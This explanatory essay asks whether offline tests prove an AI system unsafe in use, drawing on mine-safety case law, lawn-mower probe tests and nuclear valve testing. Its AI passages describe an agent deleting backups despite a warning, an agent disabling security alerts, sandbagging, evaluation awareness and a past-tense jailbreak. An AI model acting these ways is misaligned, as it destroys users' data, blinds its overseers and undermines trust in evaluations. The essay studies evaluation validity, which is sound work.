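# Whether offline or dormant tests can establish that an AI system is unsafe when deployed

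## What a test outside live operation would have to show

Developers, regulators and independent evaluators test AI systems before release, in settings cut off from real users, and they often treat a failure there as evidence that the system would be dangerous in ordinary use. People made the same inference about machines long before AI. Engineers inspect pumps that aren't running and test car parts on a bench, and courts have to decide what the findings prove about the pump or car in operation.

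A coding agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Suppose evaluators put one in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computing environment, and tell it to free disk space. One folder contains a note that reads "backups, do not delete." The agent deletes the folder anyway in 12 of 40 runs, and one evaluator reports that the product is unsafe. Evaluators run real tests much like this one. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which agents come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles.

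### Terms

Live operation is a system doing its ordinary work, with real users or surroundings and real consequences. An offline test is any test outside live operation, whether on a bench, in a sandbox, in simulation or on recorded data. The agent's 40 runs were offline tests. An idle test, which engineers also call a dormant or static test, is an offline test or inspection of equipment that is installed but not running, such as checking the guard on a switched-off saw. A silent trial, or shadow mode, is closer to live operation. The system receives live inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs. For example, the agent might propose deletions on a customer's real server while the staff continue to clear the disk by hand.

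A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can cause harm, even if it has not yet done so. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm in use with how bad that harm would be. A frayed cable in a locked cabinet is a hazard, but it poses very little risk while the power is off. Transfer is the extent to which a test's findings hold in live operation, and most disputes about offline tests are about transfer.

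### What "unsafe" can mean

The evaluator who calls the product unsafe may be making any of three claims, and they differ in how much evidence they need.

The most modest claim is that a hazard exists. One run is enough to show this if the evaluators read it correctly. For instance, they have to rule out that the agent had first copied the backups elsewhere. Misreadings are common enough to worry about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review with guidance from over 100 experts, that many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to measure.

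Showing that the system breaches a rule or standard requires the same observation, plus the text of the rule and a reason to think that it covers the case. If the developer's rule forbids the agent to delete anything against an explicit warning, in any setting, one clean run in which the agent does so shows a breach. A run on dummy files in a sandbox would not be enough if the rule concerned only customers' files. For AI safety there is often no exact text to apply. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) contrasts safety with fairness, for which regulations contain some precise specifications, and observes that much safety work still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

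Precise wording does not always settle a dispute either. The same paper describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer used the same data to reply that the tool met another definition of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

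The hardest claim to establish is that the risk in use is unacceptable. It requires estimates of how likely harm is in live operation and how much damage it would do, as well as a threshold for tolerable risk. Developers mostly set that threshold themselves, and Bengio and colleagues report that companies often do so implicitly. They also report that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Some companies count only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, the agent's deletion of backups might be acceptable if tired administrators delete them about as often.

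Engineers who want to show that a system is safe enough to run often write a safety case, an organised argument that sets out their reasoning and evidence for one specified setting. Someone who claims that a product is unacceptably dangerous needs to make the same kind of argument and specify the context in which the product is dangerous.

### From the bad result to the risk in use

For the agent's 12 deletions to show an unacceptable risk to customers, four further things have to be true:

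1. The system that failed the test is the system in use.
2. The conditions of the test occur in use.
3. The behaviour occurs there often enough to matter.
4. The behaviour leads to harm that nothing stops.

Any of these links can fail. Evaluators may have tested the model with a makeshift harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, while the product runs a later version of the model or has no delete command. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a modern AI system is usually a pipeline of models, data sources and infrastructure with people at the end of it, so a benchmark run on one model gives a limited view of the whole. A test can also understate the danger, for example if the sandboxed agent could reach only one disk but the product holds an administrator's password for the entire network.

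Even if the tested and deployed systems are the same, a test must also show that the trigger situation, the circumstance in which the unsafe behaviour can occur, arises for customers. The agent can ignore a warning only where it meets one. Here the trigger situation consists of a full disk, a folder that the agent can delete and a note that forbids deleting it. Customers who keep their backups on a machine the agent can't reach will never produce that combination. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual pre-release tests as a mix of prompts that testers select for being difficult, severe or adversarial, partly to see how a model responds in situations that are very unlikely to occur in real traffic. Selecting prompts this way is sensible for finding hazards, but the resulting tests are not a good sample of ordinary work.

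Even a realistic test may not show how a system will behave in deployment, because it can model the wrong setting. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs and implements a company's security infrastructure in a test so convincing that the model treats it as real. If the company then uses the model in a different arrangement, the result is what the paper calls "eval-deployment mismatch". Vadlamani and colleagues also mention data that shift over time, users who adapt to a system's outputs and unintended uses, so a trigger situation that no customer encounters today may be common in a year.

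Suppose some customers keep labelled backups on the disks that the agent cleans. In one test scenario, the agent ignored 12 of 40 warnings. To turn that share into a rate of failures in use, we would also need to know how many such warnings come up in a month of a customer's work. The share itself may also be different in use. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, concludes that without countermeasures it compromises the conclusions people draw from evaluations. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen compared did worse in the evaluation than in comparable live situations, although one might expect a model to behave better when it notices a test. How frequent failures must be to make the agent unsafe depends on the damage they do. One lost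 backup in 100,000 tasks may be a nuisance to a hobbyist but a disaster for a hospital.

Finally, a deletion may not cause a loss, because the model usually operates with safeguards. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harm, such as a permission limit, a person who approves each deletion, or a second copy in another building. Bengio and colleagues describe the general strategy as defence-in-depth, which uses several independent layers so that if one fails, others still hold. A customer with all three safeguards might never notice that the agent ignores warnings.

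The safeguards in that description may not be independent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a case from the company's internal use. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An agent that misreads an instruction in this way can cause harm and disable a safeguard in the same step, so that the layers of protection fail together. Anyone who discounts a bad test result because of safeguards therefore has to show that those safeguards would work against the behaviour in question.

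All four links have to hold at once, so an evaluator who is 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of the whole chain (0.8⁴). If a link fails, the test may have produced a false alarm, marking a system as unsafe when it is acceptably safe in use. But a failed link removes only one argument for danger, and the product may still be dangerous for a reason the sandbox didn't cover. The modest claim that the tested system has a hazard doesn't depend on any of the four links, so it is unaffected.

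### Bugs that are present and bugs that matter

The computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a hardware multiplier at his university that took two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can sample only a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical ones. But a single wrong product is enough to refute the claim that the multiplier is correct.

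The maxim has exceptions. The software writer Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that trying every input can prove a function correct if the set of inputs is small and finite, and that tests always prove the absence of bugs for the inputs they covered. AI models have far too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment and that evaluations are proxies for the situations in which it will be used.

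A single bad run, such as the one with the deleted backups, proves that the agent does not always heed warnings, though even a thousand clean runs could not prove that it always does. But being unsafe in use is different from being incorrect for some input, as Dijkstra's example of the multiplier shows. He remarks that the multiplier will perform practically none of its possible multiplications during its lifetime. Ten years of continuous work would cover less than a thousandth of the possible pairs of numbers. Suppose it gives a wrong product for one pair, which includes a number above 100 million. If the machine's only program multiplies prices below a million, no user will ever encounter the bug. If the faulty pair were 2 and 3, the bug would be a danger every day. A test would find one wrong product in either case, so judging whether the machine is unsafe in use also requires knowing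 how people use it.

Dijkstra insisted that every multiplication be correct because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to do. This is a strong reason to repair a known bug and a fair reason for a buyer to be wary of a machine that has one, but it is not evidence that the bug will come up in use.

His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This often works for reachability in ordinary software too, since an engineer can sometimes read the code and show that no path leads to the faulty line. It works much less well for an AI model. A model that is not running is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, and according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Inspecting an idle model will therefore seldom reveal whether it would ignore a warning, or when.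 The model's surroundings are easier to check. For example, an engineer can confirm that the agent's account has no right to delete files in the backup folder, even if they know nothing about the model's internals.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues write that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk. They call this the "evaluation gap" and attribute it to three limitations of current methods.

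Many tests measure the wrong thing. For example, a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. In experiments, some models have also done worse on tests than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

A valid test score may also fail to predict how a system behaves in use. In one study the review cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

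And testers cannot foresee every way of failing. Researchers got past safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Nearly all of these examples are good results that misled people. They support Dijkstra's half of the argument, that a clean test proves little. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, does not mean that the risks are low. The review offers much less on bad results, though it acknowledges that some troubling behaviours in experiments, such as models producing false information to complete a task, may not generalise to real-world deployment. OpenAI also writes that evaluation awareness may lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in production. Test results can therefore differ from deployment behaviour in either direction, but the existence of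 this gap does not show which way a particular result errs. A developer is not justified in dismissing the 12 deletions merely by citing the gap, nor is an evaluator justified in ignoring it.

Bengio and colleagues write that understanding the risk in practice requires examining real deployments, including how different users interact with the system and what consequences follow. But OpenAI notes that some failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, and others too consequential to risk in deployment. For example, no hospital would give the agent access to its only backups to find out whether it deletes them.

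## Safety violations found on machines that were not running

US mine inspectors often find defects on idle machines. For decades, mining companies have argued that such defects break no safety rule, and they have mostly lost.

The inspectors work for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, and write a citation for each violation they find. An operator can contest a citation before an administrative law judge. Either side can then ask the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC, or "the Commission") to review the judge's decision. The Commission's decisions set precedent, while a single judge's decision binds only the parties to the case.

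### The "available for use" rule

The leading precedent is FMSHRC's *MSHA v. Ideal Basic Industries* (1981). An inspector at a quarry and cement mill found a parked track mobile, a locomotive-like vehicle that moves railway freight cars. The hydraulic coupling at one end was broken, but the manual coupling at the other end worked. The standard required operators to correct defects affecting safety "before the equipment is used", and the judge threw out the citation because MSHA had not proved that anyone had used the broken coupling.

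The Commission reversed him on two grounds. First, it concluded from the evidence that the vehicle had been running while the coupling was broken. That was enough for a violation because workers could have used the broken coupling, and using it would have affected safety. Managers had told them not to, but the two couplings looked the same and there was no evidence that anyone had conspicuously marked the broken one. Second, the Commission said that even without proof that the vehicle had moved, it was in "use" because it was "located in a normal work area, fully capable of being operated". Otherwise an operator could run unsafe equipment and avoid a citation by shutting it down when an inspector arrived.

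"Use" in this sense is much wider than live operation. A machine can legally be in use while it stands in a yard with its engine off.

The Commission relied on the second ground again in *MSHA v. Mountain Parkway Stone* (1990), which concerned a boom truck with leaking hydraulics, no doors, no lights and a rag in place of a fuel cap. The operator said that the truck had not been used for some time. Five of its seven employees were paving a site 10 to 12 miles away, and it planned to fix any defects before digging resumed. The Commission rejected this argument, partly because it found evidence that workers had used the truck in its defective state. It gave more weight to the truck's "turn-key" condition, meaning that anyone could start it by turning the ignition key. The repair plan was no defence because the operator had not assigned anyone to the job.

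In both of those cases there was some evidence that people had recently run the machine, but there was none in *Secretary of Labor v. Alan Lee Good* (2001), another Commission precedent. An inspector at a gravel quarry found a shop truck with the keys inside and a parking brake that would not latch. The supervisor did not know when anyone had last driven it or would next drive it. The operator, who was fined $55, argued that the brake standard covered only equipment due for use during that shift. But this standard required operators to maintain all braking systems in functional condition and did not mention use. The Commission held that it applied to any self-propelled machine that nobody had "tagged out of operation and parked for repairs". It added that this reading avoids the problem of an operator who doesn't expect to need a truck with bad brakes and then drives it after all.

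The Commission combined these rulings in *Secretary of Labor v. Wake Stone Corporation* (2014). Unless a standard contains specific limiting language, a requirement to keep equipment in functional condition applies even when the equipment is not running, until the operator removes it from service. In a later case, a judge accepted a horn that worked at the start of the shift and then became intermittent. The Commission also reversed that ruling, because horns must work at all times.

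### What removal from service requires

According to a Mine Safety and Health Administration handbook quoted in the trade magazine Rock Products, a loader or truck is not out of service just because the operator has stopped using it, if someone could easily restart it.

Hanging a warning tag on a defective machine may not end the violation. In *Eastern Associated Coal* (1979), a precedent the Commission discusses in *Ideal Basic*, the operator had hung a danger tag on a jitney, a small mine vehicle, whose parking brake did not work. The jitney could still run and was in a working area, so anyone could have ignored the tag. The Commission held that the violation continued.

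MSHA's instructions to inspectors are a little more lenient. Many mines have a "ready line", where machines are kept for immediate use. The *Metal and Nonmetal General Inspection Procedures Handbook* (2009) says inspectors must check these machines for safety defects unless the operator has tagged or marked them as out of service. The tag should list the defects and prohibit use until they are corrected. Operators can also move a defective machine to a posted area for out-of-service equipment. Rock Products objects to more drastic measures, arguing that it makes no sense to remove a loader's tyres or weld its doors shut because of a faulty back-up alarm.

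*LTM Incorporated* (2011), a single judge's decision, gives a clear example of a machine removed from service. The machine was a stacker, a long conveyor that builds stockpiles, next to a working crusher in Oregon. Its main switch was off, with a lock through the handle and a tag naming the only employee allowed to remove the lock. That employee had since died. His lock was still in place at the hearing two years later, and the manager did not know where the key was.

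The inspector believed the operator had nevertheless run the stacker two months before his visit. He pointed to a small pile of stone near the end of the conveyor, and at the hearing he added that some metal surfaces in his photographs looked too polished for a machine that had stood unused near the coast. The judge found neither point reliable, because a loader had clearly built almost all of the stockpile and nobody had established how fast those metals rust. The judge accepted MSHA's general worry that an operator might lock equipment only to avoid inspections, but found that MSHA had not shown that this had happened here or that the stacker was available for use.

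### Machines that nobody had yet checked before a shift

Operators have had more success arguing that an examination would have caught the defect before any miner drove the machine. Mine standards require someone to examine a vehicle before it goes into operation on a shift.

Judge George Koutras, whom the Commission had reversed in *Ideal Basic*, accepted this in *Loudoun Quarries* (2012), reproduced by the legal research service Ezel. The brake lights on a spare loader did not work. An employee had started the engine for the inspector and checked the fluids and the other lights, but he could not see the brake lights from the cab and had no one to help him. Nobody had done a full examination, which took about an hour, because nobody planned to use the loader. The inspector described the company's policy on these examinations as very good. Koutras vacated the citation, holding that MSHA had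 acted prematurely.

Another judge, L. Zane Gill, had ruled similarly in 2011 in a case about horns that failed on an excavator and a dozer at the Wake Stone quarry. The superintendent had insisted on a pre-operation check before the MSHA inspection, which revealed the fault. Gill reasoned that an operator who finds a bad horn this way and repairs it has maintained the horn, and that a penalty would discourage thorough checks.

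The Commission reversed this ruling in *Wake Stone*. Mine operators are strictly liable, so MSHA needed to prove only that the horns did not work and that the vehicles were still in service. The Commission also thought Gill had the incentives backwards. If a last-minute check protected operators from citations, they could demand one whenever an inspector appeared, as Wake Stone had done.

*Wake Stone* leaves some room for Koutras's view because the two cases involved different standards. The horn standard requires working horns without qualification. Koutras was applying a standard that requires operators to correct defects "in a timely manner to prevent the creation of a hazard to persons". An operator could argue that this is the kind of limiting language for which the Commission made an exception. It helps that argument that *Ideal Basic* interpreted words that are no longer in force.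 In 1988, as the Commission noted in *Mountain Parkway*, the Department of Labor replaced the old rule about correcting defects before use with rules that include the "timely manner" standard. But *Loudoun Quarries* is one judge's decision, and *Wake Stone* cites *Ideal Basic* as good law.

### A mine that was idle when the inspector came

Sometimes a whole site is idle. *Secretary of Labor v. Northern Illinois Service Company* concerned two small limestone mines. Judge Gill decided the case alone in 2014, after the Commission had reversed his earlier decision.

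At the second mine, nobody was crushing stone when the inspector came in September 2011, although customers could still buy stone from earlier work. He found four unlabeled circuit breakers. They fed cables for engine heaters that nobody had used for four years and that the company had no plans to use again. The company argued that there could be no violation without active mining. Gill upheld the citation, with a penalty of $100, and treated the disuse only as a mitigating circumstance when he assessed the company's negligence.

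The first mine had just reopened after its winter break and was in partial production. The inspector found a half-inch tear in the outer jacket of a power cable. The company said it was working through a list of start-up checks and had put more urgent items first. Gill replied that this had no bearing on whether there was a violation, though it did matter in assessing negligence. So did the foreman's evidence that he had looked at the cable and missed the tear, which was on the underside. Together, these two points reduced the penalty from $108 to $101.

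### Proving danger separately from breach

None of these rulings required MSHA to prove that anyone was likely to be hurt. Mine law deals with that mainly through a separate finding, that a violation is "significant and substantial", which is one of the requirements for tougher enforcement. The Commission set out a four-part test for it in *Mathies Coal* (1984). As Gill quotes the test in *Northern Illinois*, MSHA must prove:

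1. a violation of a mandatory safety standard;
2. a discrete safety hazard, meaning a measure of danger to safety, to which the violation contributes;
3. a reasonable likelihood that the hazard will result in an injury;
4. a reasonable likelihood that the injury will be reasonably serious.

A finding on an idle machine proves the first part and helps with the second. The third part is about the future, and the Commission has told judges to assume that normal mining operations continue and that nobody repairs the defect. The judge can therefore apply a finding on a parked machine to live operation without deciding whether the machine would have started that day or whether a mechanic would have noticed the fault first. MSHA still needs evidence of how people at that mine normally work to establish the likelihood of injury.

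Two defects on one service truck at the first Northern Illinois mine show the difference. The truck carried an acetylene torch with a pressure gauge stuck at 15 pounds per square inch. Acetylene can ignite without a spark above that pressure, and a worker relying on the gauge would not know the pressure was too high. A mechanic had used the torch that same day. Gill found that a fatal accident was reasonably likely with continued use, so the violation was significant and substantial. The truck's horn also did not work, and a truck of that size could kill someone. But there was only one other miner on the site, and Gill agreed with the inspector that an injury was unlikely. He upheld the horn violation but did not find it significant and substantial. The penalty was still $1,203 because the company had been highly negligent in not checking the horn.

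Even a machine that has malfunctioned in operation can fail the third part. The National Law Review's *Defective loader moves too slowly to cause injury judge says* describes a small loader at an Indiana cement plant that kept moving after its operator put it in neutral and let go of the controls. The judge found a violation, but also found that an injury was not reasonably likely because the loader moved so slowly.

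### Reasonably predictable exposure in workplace law

Outside mines, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues citations, and a different review commission hears disputes. Proving a violation in these cases requires showing that workers were exposed to the danger.

That commission's test comes from *Gilles and Cotting* (1976). OSHA must show that exposure is reasonably predictable, meaning that workers have been, are or will be in the zone of danger. It does not have to show that a worker was in danger at the time of the inspection. The commission applied the same test in *Fabricated Metal Products* (1997) and made clear that it covers workers who enter the zone inadvertently as well as those whose job requires it. In *Jefferson Smurfit* (1991), a charge of inadequate machine guarding failed this test. Workers could physically reach the dangerous part, but that did not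 show that they were exposed, given how the machine functioned and how they operated it.

Mine law is stricter about guards. In *Northern Illinois*, the guard on a conveyor pulley had openings of about four by six inches, large enough for a hand. The foreman reached through one to grease the machine only after switching it off. Gill upheld the violation "however unlikely it was" that anyone would get a hand caught, because the mine standard covers contact through stumbling or carelessness.

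In mine law, miners' exposure to a hazard can still affect whether there was a violation if the wording of the standard makes it relevant. In *Alan Lee Good*, the inspector also cited two raised platforms that had no handrails at one end. The standard applied to elevated walkways, and according to the evidence, miners serviced the machinery from another part of the platforms and had no reason to go to the open end. The Commission reversed the judge and found no violation.

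### A parked loader under both systems

In 1986, Judge Koutras decided a case about a loader with a defective parking brake at a surface coal mine. The loader was parked outside the pit with its engine off and its bucket on the ground. According to the inspector's testimony in the FMSHRC record, the frozen ground had ruts and soft mud.

Under the available-for-use rule, the loader's brake had to work if the loader would start, stood where people normally worked and had not been removed from service. Koutras found a violation. According to Ezel's summary of the decision, however, he set aside the finding that it was significant and substantial, because the loader was on level ground and out of service. The hazard in the second part of the *Mathies* test is that the loader rolls away, which is unlikely on level ground.

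Suppose instead that drivers leave the loader every evening at the top of a ramp, above a path that miners take to the workshop. The defect and the breach are the same, but normal operations now include people walking below and a driver who relies on the parking brake. An injury is reasonably likely, and a loader that hits someone will probably injure them seriously. MSHA would have a good case on all four parts.

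Suppose the loader is instead in a factory yard, under workplace law, and a similar brake standard applies. If drivers use it every week and park it on a slope where others walk, OSHA can show predictable exposure, even if the loader was idle during the inspection. If it is a spare that has stood for a year in a corner where nobody goes, and nobody intends to drive it, OSHA will probably fail to prove any violation. A mine operator with the same spare and no tag on it would still receive a citation, though probably with a small fine.

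Mine law and workplace law can therefore agree about the loader on the busy slope. They differ over a defective machine that is ready to run but unlikely to be used. Mine law treats the defect as a breach and considers the danger at a later stage, while workplace law may find no breach at all. In terms of the four links between a bad test result and risk in use, a mine citation can stand before MSHA has shown how often the defect would matter or what harm would follow.

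### What the rule presumes

The available-for-use rule rests on two presumptions about what happens after the inspector leaves.

The first assumption is that the defect will still be there when the machine starts. This is very likely for a broken coupling or a faulty horn, since neither repairs itself. The main doubt is whether a person would repair it first, which is why the judges disagreed about pre-shift checks. The evidence in these cases supports the Commission's caution. The employee at Loudoun had started the loader and looked it over without discovering that its brake lights did not work, although he had not attempted a full examination. The foreman at Northern Illinois had driven his truck for more than six hours without trying the horn.

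The presumption is weaker when inspection leaves the equipment's condition in doubt. The Northern Illinois inspector also cited a frayed seat belt, and Gill vacated that citation because only the inspector's opinion supported the claim that the belt might break in a rollover. Some defects appear only under load, so inspecting a parked machine will not reveal them. The coding agent is even less like the dead horn, because it deleted the backups in only some of its runs.

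The second presumption is that someone will start the machine. The Commission has good practical reasons for presuming this: inspectors visit rarely, plans change, and an operator who really doesn't intend to use a truck can lock and tag it. These reasons support putting the burden on the operator, but they give little evidence of whether a particular truck was ever going to move. In *Alan Lee Good*, the supervisor did not know when anyone would next drive his truck, and the Commission could decide the case without finding out.

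## Engineering tests on equipment at rest

Testing a machine at rest works best for properties that stay the same when it starts, as the gap between a guard and a blade usually does. Inspecting a valve in an empty pipe, however, cannot measure the force needed to close it against flowing steam. Engineers also have to test standby equipment, such as emergency pumps, because it is idle for nearly all of its life and a fault can go unnoticed until the equipment is needed.

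### Whether a foot can reach the blade

The blades of walk-behind power mowers injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States, according to Judge Gee's opinion in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980). In 1979, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, had issued a safety standard for these mowers. One of its rules is that a probe shaped like a human foot must not be able to touch the blade of a rotary mower.

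CPSC's engineers run this test with the engine off, following the agency's *Engineering Test Manual Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (1985). They remove the spark plug and set the housing at its highest setting and the blade at its lowest, so the test covers the most exposed position a user could choose. They then turn the blade slowly while pushing the probe under the edge of the housing. They keep the probe's sole on the ground and stop pushing when the housing lifts or the horizontal force reaches four pounds. Then they pull the probe out, tilting its toe up as far as it will go without lifting the mower. The mower fails if the probe touches the blade or forces part of the mower into the blade's path.

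The result transfers well to a running mower because the wheels hold the housing at the same height and the blade sweeps the same circle at any speed. Air-cushion mowers are an exception. They float while they run and settle on the ground when they stop, so a probe might not fit under one at rest. The engineers first run the mower at its maximum recommended speed and measure how high the housing floats. They then switch it off, mount it at that height and use the probe as usual.

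The test also depends on how closely the probe resembles a foot. Persensky and Ramey (1977), in *Power Lawn Mowers*, photographed the right feet of 201 people, aged 9 to 66, under a metal panel representing the mower housing. Of the three existing probes they compared with the feet, a British design, which CPSC adopted, came closest. But every participant could put some part of the foot where the probe would not go, so a mower that only just passed might not have fully protected any of them. Contact between the probe and the blade is therefore good evidence that a real foot could reach the blade, but a pass is weaker evidence that no foot could.

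### The part of the probe test that the court set aside

The original standard required the probe test along the rear of the mower and at the discharge chute, where the cut grass comes out. Mower manufacturers challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. They accepted that the rear needed a test but argued that CPSC had no good evidence of foot injuries at the chute.

CPSC had a study of 36 foot injuries from mower blades, one of which happened when the operator put a foot into the blade's path at the chute while holding the handle. Gee held that this was too little evidence, since the sample was not random and nobody could estimate a rate from one incident. The court vacated the chute test, even though the industry's own voluntary standard included one.

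The decision depended on how likely injury was. Gee weighed the severity and probability of an injury against the rule's burden on manufacturers and consumers. A remote chance of an extremely severe injury could justify a rule, but he did not consider broken or amputated toes that severe, so CPSC had to show that such injuries were significantly likely. Showing that a probe can reach the blade cannot establish that likelihood, just as physical reach did not prove exposure in the workplace case *Jefferson Smurfit*.

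The court demanded less evidence for a test of the shields that keep feet out. CPSC's engineers pull on a shield with up to 50 pounds of force and look for cracks, separation or permanent bending. Few known injuries had come from weak shields, and the manufacturers argued that this made the test invalid. Gee upheld it because the manufacturers had conceded that shields were necessary at the rear, and a broken shield gives no protection. CPSC did not need to count victims separately for each way a necessary safeguard could fail.

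CPSC also considered letting manufacturers use tests to show that a blade was harmless. Experts found that the suggested tests measured damage to an inanimate object and did not adequately show whether the blade would injure a person, so a bad result would have been as hard to interpret as a good one.

Engineers can't measure a blade's stopping time on a mower at rest. The standard requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the operator releases the control. CPSC's engineers run the mower at full speed for at least six minutes, then release the control and time how long the blade takes to stop. They repeat the measurement until they have ten results.

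CPSC chose three seconds mainly on the basis of experiments that timed how long people took to get from the handle to the blade. In one, five subjects moving casually took 2.81 seconds on average. The manufacturers objected that the experiments were artificial, because real users would fear a noisy machine and stay away longer. Gee rejected the objection, noting that the record contained no evidence that people would be slower in more realistic conditions. He was deciding only whether CPSC had enough evidence for its rule, not whether the experiments were realistic, but the manufacturers could not defeat an unfavourable result just by pointing out that it came from a test.

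### Valves that fail only under pressure

In nuclear plants, motor-operated valves let in emergency cooling water and seal off broken pipes. An electric motor opens and closes each valve, usually on a signal from the control room. The engineering code for these valves requires a stroke test, in which operators open and close the valve and time its movement, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe.

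On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost all feedwater, the water that its steam generators need to carry heat away from the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes the failures. One of the two main feedwater pumps sped up and shut down. The reactor shut down 30 seconds later, and then the valves that supplied steam to the other main pump closed needlessly. An auxiliary system should have taken over, but an operator made an error, two of its redundant valves malfunctioned, and the turbines driving both its pumps ran too fast and shut down. The steam generators had essentially boiled dry before any water reached them. Workers opened the valves and restarted the pumps from outside the control room, in time to prevent major damage or an abnormal release of radioactivity.

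The two auxiliary valves were normally open, but someone had closed them inadvertently, and they would not reopen on a signal from the control room. According to NRC inspectors, this alone was enough to keep auxiliary water from both steam generators. Each valve had a torque switch, which protects the motor by cutting its power when the load gets too high. A second switch should have bypassed the torque switch until the valve was off its seat. The plant's instructions for setting the second switch were too vague, and the torque switch could cut the power before the valve had moved. When workers turned the handwheels a little, they apparently reset the torque switches, and the motors then opened the valves fully.

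The turbines probably failed for a different reason. Toledo Edison, which ran the plant, believed that steam had condensed in the supply pipes and that the water had entered the turbines as they started. The longest pipes connected each turbine to the opposite steam generator, and the company said that nobody had ever tested the system on those pipes alone. In earlier tests, which the company discussed with the manufacturer, injecting water into a running turbine slowed it down, but injecting water during a start made it speed up. Anyone who had tested only a running turbine would have wrongly expected water to slow it during a start too.

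Four years later, the NRC wrote to every nuclear plant operator about motor-operated valves. Its letter, *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989), known as Generic Letter 89-10, said that stroke tests were useful but could not assure that a valve would work under design-basis conditions, the normal and accident conditions that the plant must be able to handle. The NRC now expected valves to fail under those conditions "much more often than had previously been estimated".

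The physics of a gate valve explains why an empty pipe is such an easy test. The valve closes by sliding a metal disc across the pipe. If the pressure is higher on one side of the disc, it presses the disc against its seat, and the motor has to overcome the friction. To a first approximation:

friction force = friction factor × disc area × pressure difference

Suppose a valve disc has an area of 28 square inches and has to close against a pressure difference of 1,000 pounds per square inch. With a friction factor of 0.3, the motor must overcome 8,400 pounds of friction. With a factor of 0.5, it must overcome 14,000 pounds. A motor that can deliver 10,000 pounds will close the valve in the first case but not in the second. In an empty pipe the pressure difference is zero, so this friction disappears and the valve moves freely in both cases.

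The NRC sponsored full-scale tests to measure how much force 6-inch and 10-inch gate valves needed under normal flow and under the violent flow that would follow a pipe break. NRC (1990) reported that the valves needed more force than standard industry calculations predicted with typical friction factors, regardless of fluid conditions. The NRC later reported in a notice that many plant operators had reached the same conclusion from their own experience and analyses.

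Testing a valve at moderate pressure and scaling up the result isn't a safe alternative. Generic Letter 89-10 had already warned that such tests might not extrapolate. The sponsored tests revealed one reason, described in NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-72*: high pressure and flow could damage the inside of a valve, increasing the force needed to operate it. Other tests raised doubts about how much force the motors could deliver. NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-48* (1996) reports that they called into question the efficiency a major manufacturer assumed for its actuators, which turn the motor's power into valve movement. Nuclear Engineering International reports that most operators agreed in 1996 to a joint five-year test programme to see whether valve friction got worse with age.

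The sponsored tests were themselves offline tests with a bad result, and the NRC cautiously concluded from them that installed valves of the same kind might be deficient. It then asked operators of boiling-water reactors, which use this type of valve, to assess whether the results applied to their own valves. Relevant differences included valve size, manufacturer, disc type, internal clearances, sliding-surface materials, and the pressure and flow the valve would face. Operators had to correct any deficiencies within 18 months or by the end of their next refuelling shutdown, whichever was later. The NRC allowed this much time because a separate safety assessment had found no need for immediate repairs.

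### The one-way inference

A valve that sticks when tested in an empty pipe will normally stick under pressure too. If its motor is too weak to move it in the test, the motor will also be too weak in use, provided the valve needs at least as much force to move in use as in the test. A valve that moves in the test may still stick in use, because its motor may be too weak to supply the force needed there.

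Generic Letter 89-10 asked operators to test valves at their design pressure or flow where practicable. Where they couldn't, they had to justify an alternative, such as a comparison with similar valves tested under those conditions. The letter also asked them to stroke-test every valve without pressure or flow. Failing that test would usually be reason enough to repair a valve, but passing it would show little about whether the valve would work under design conditions.

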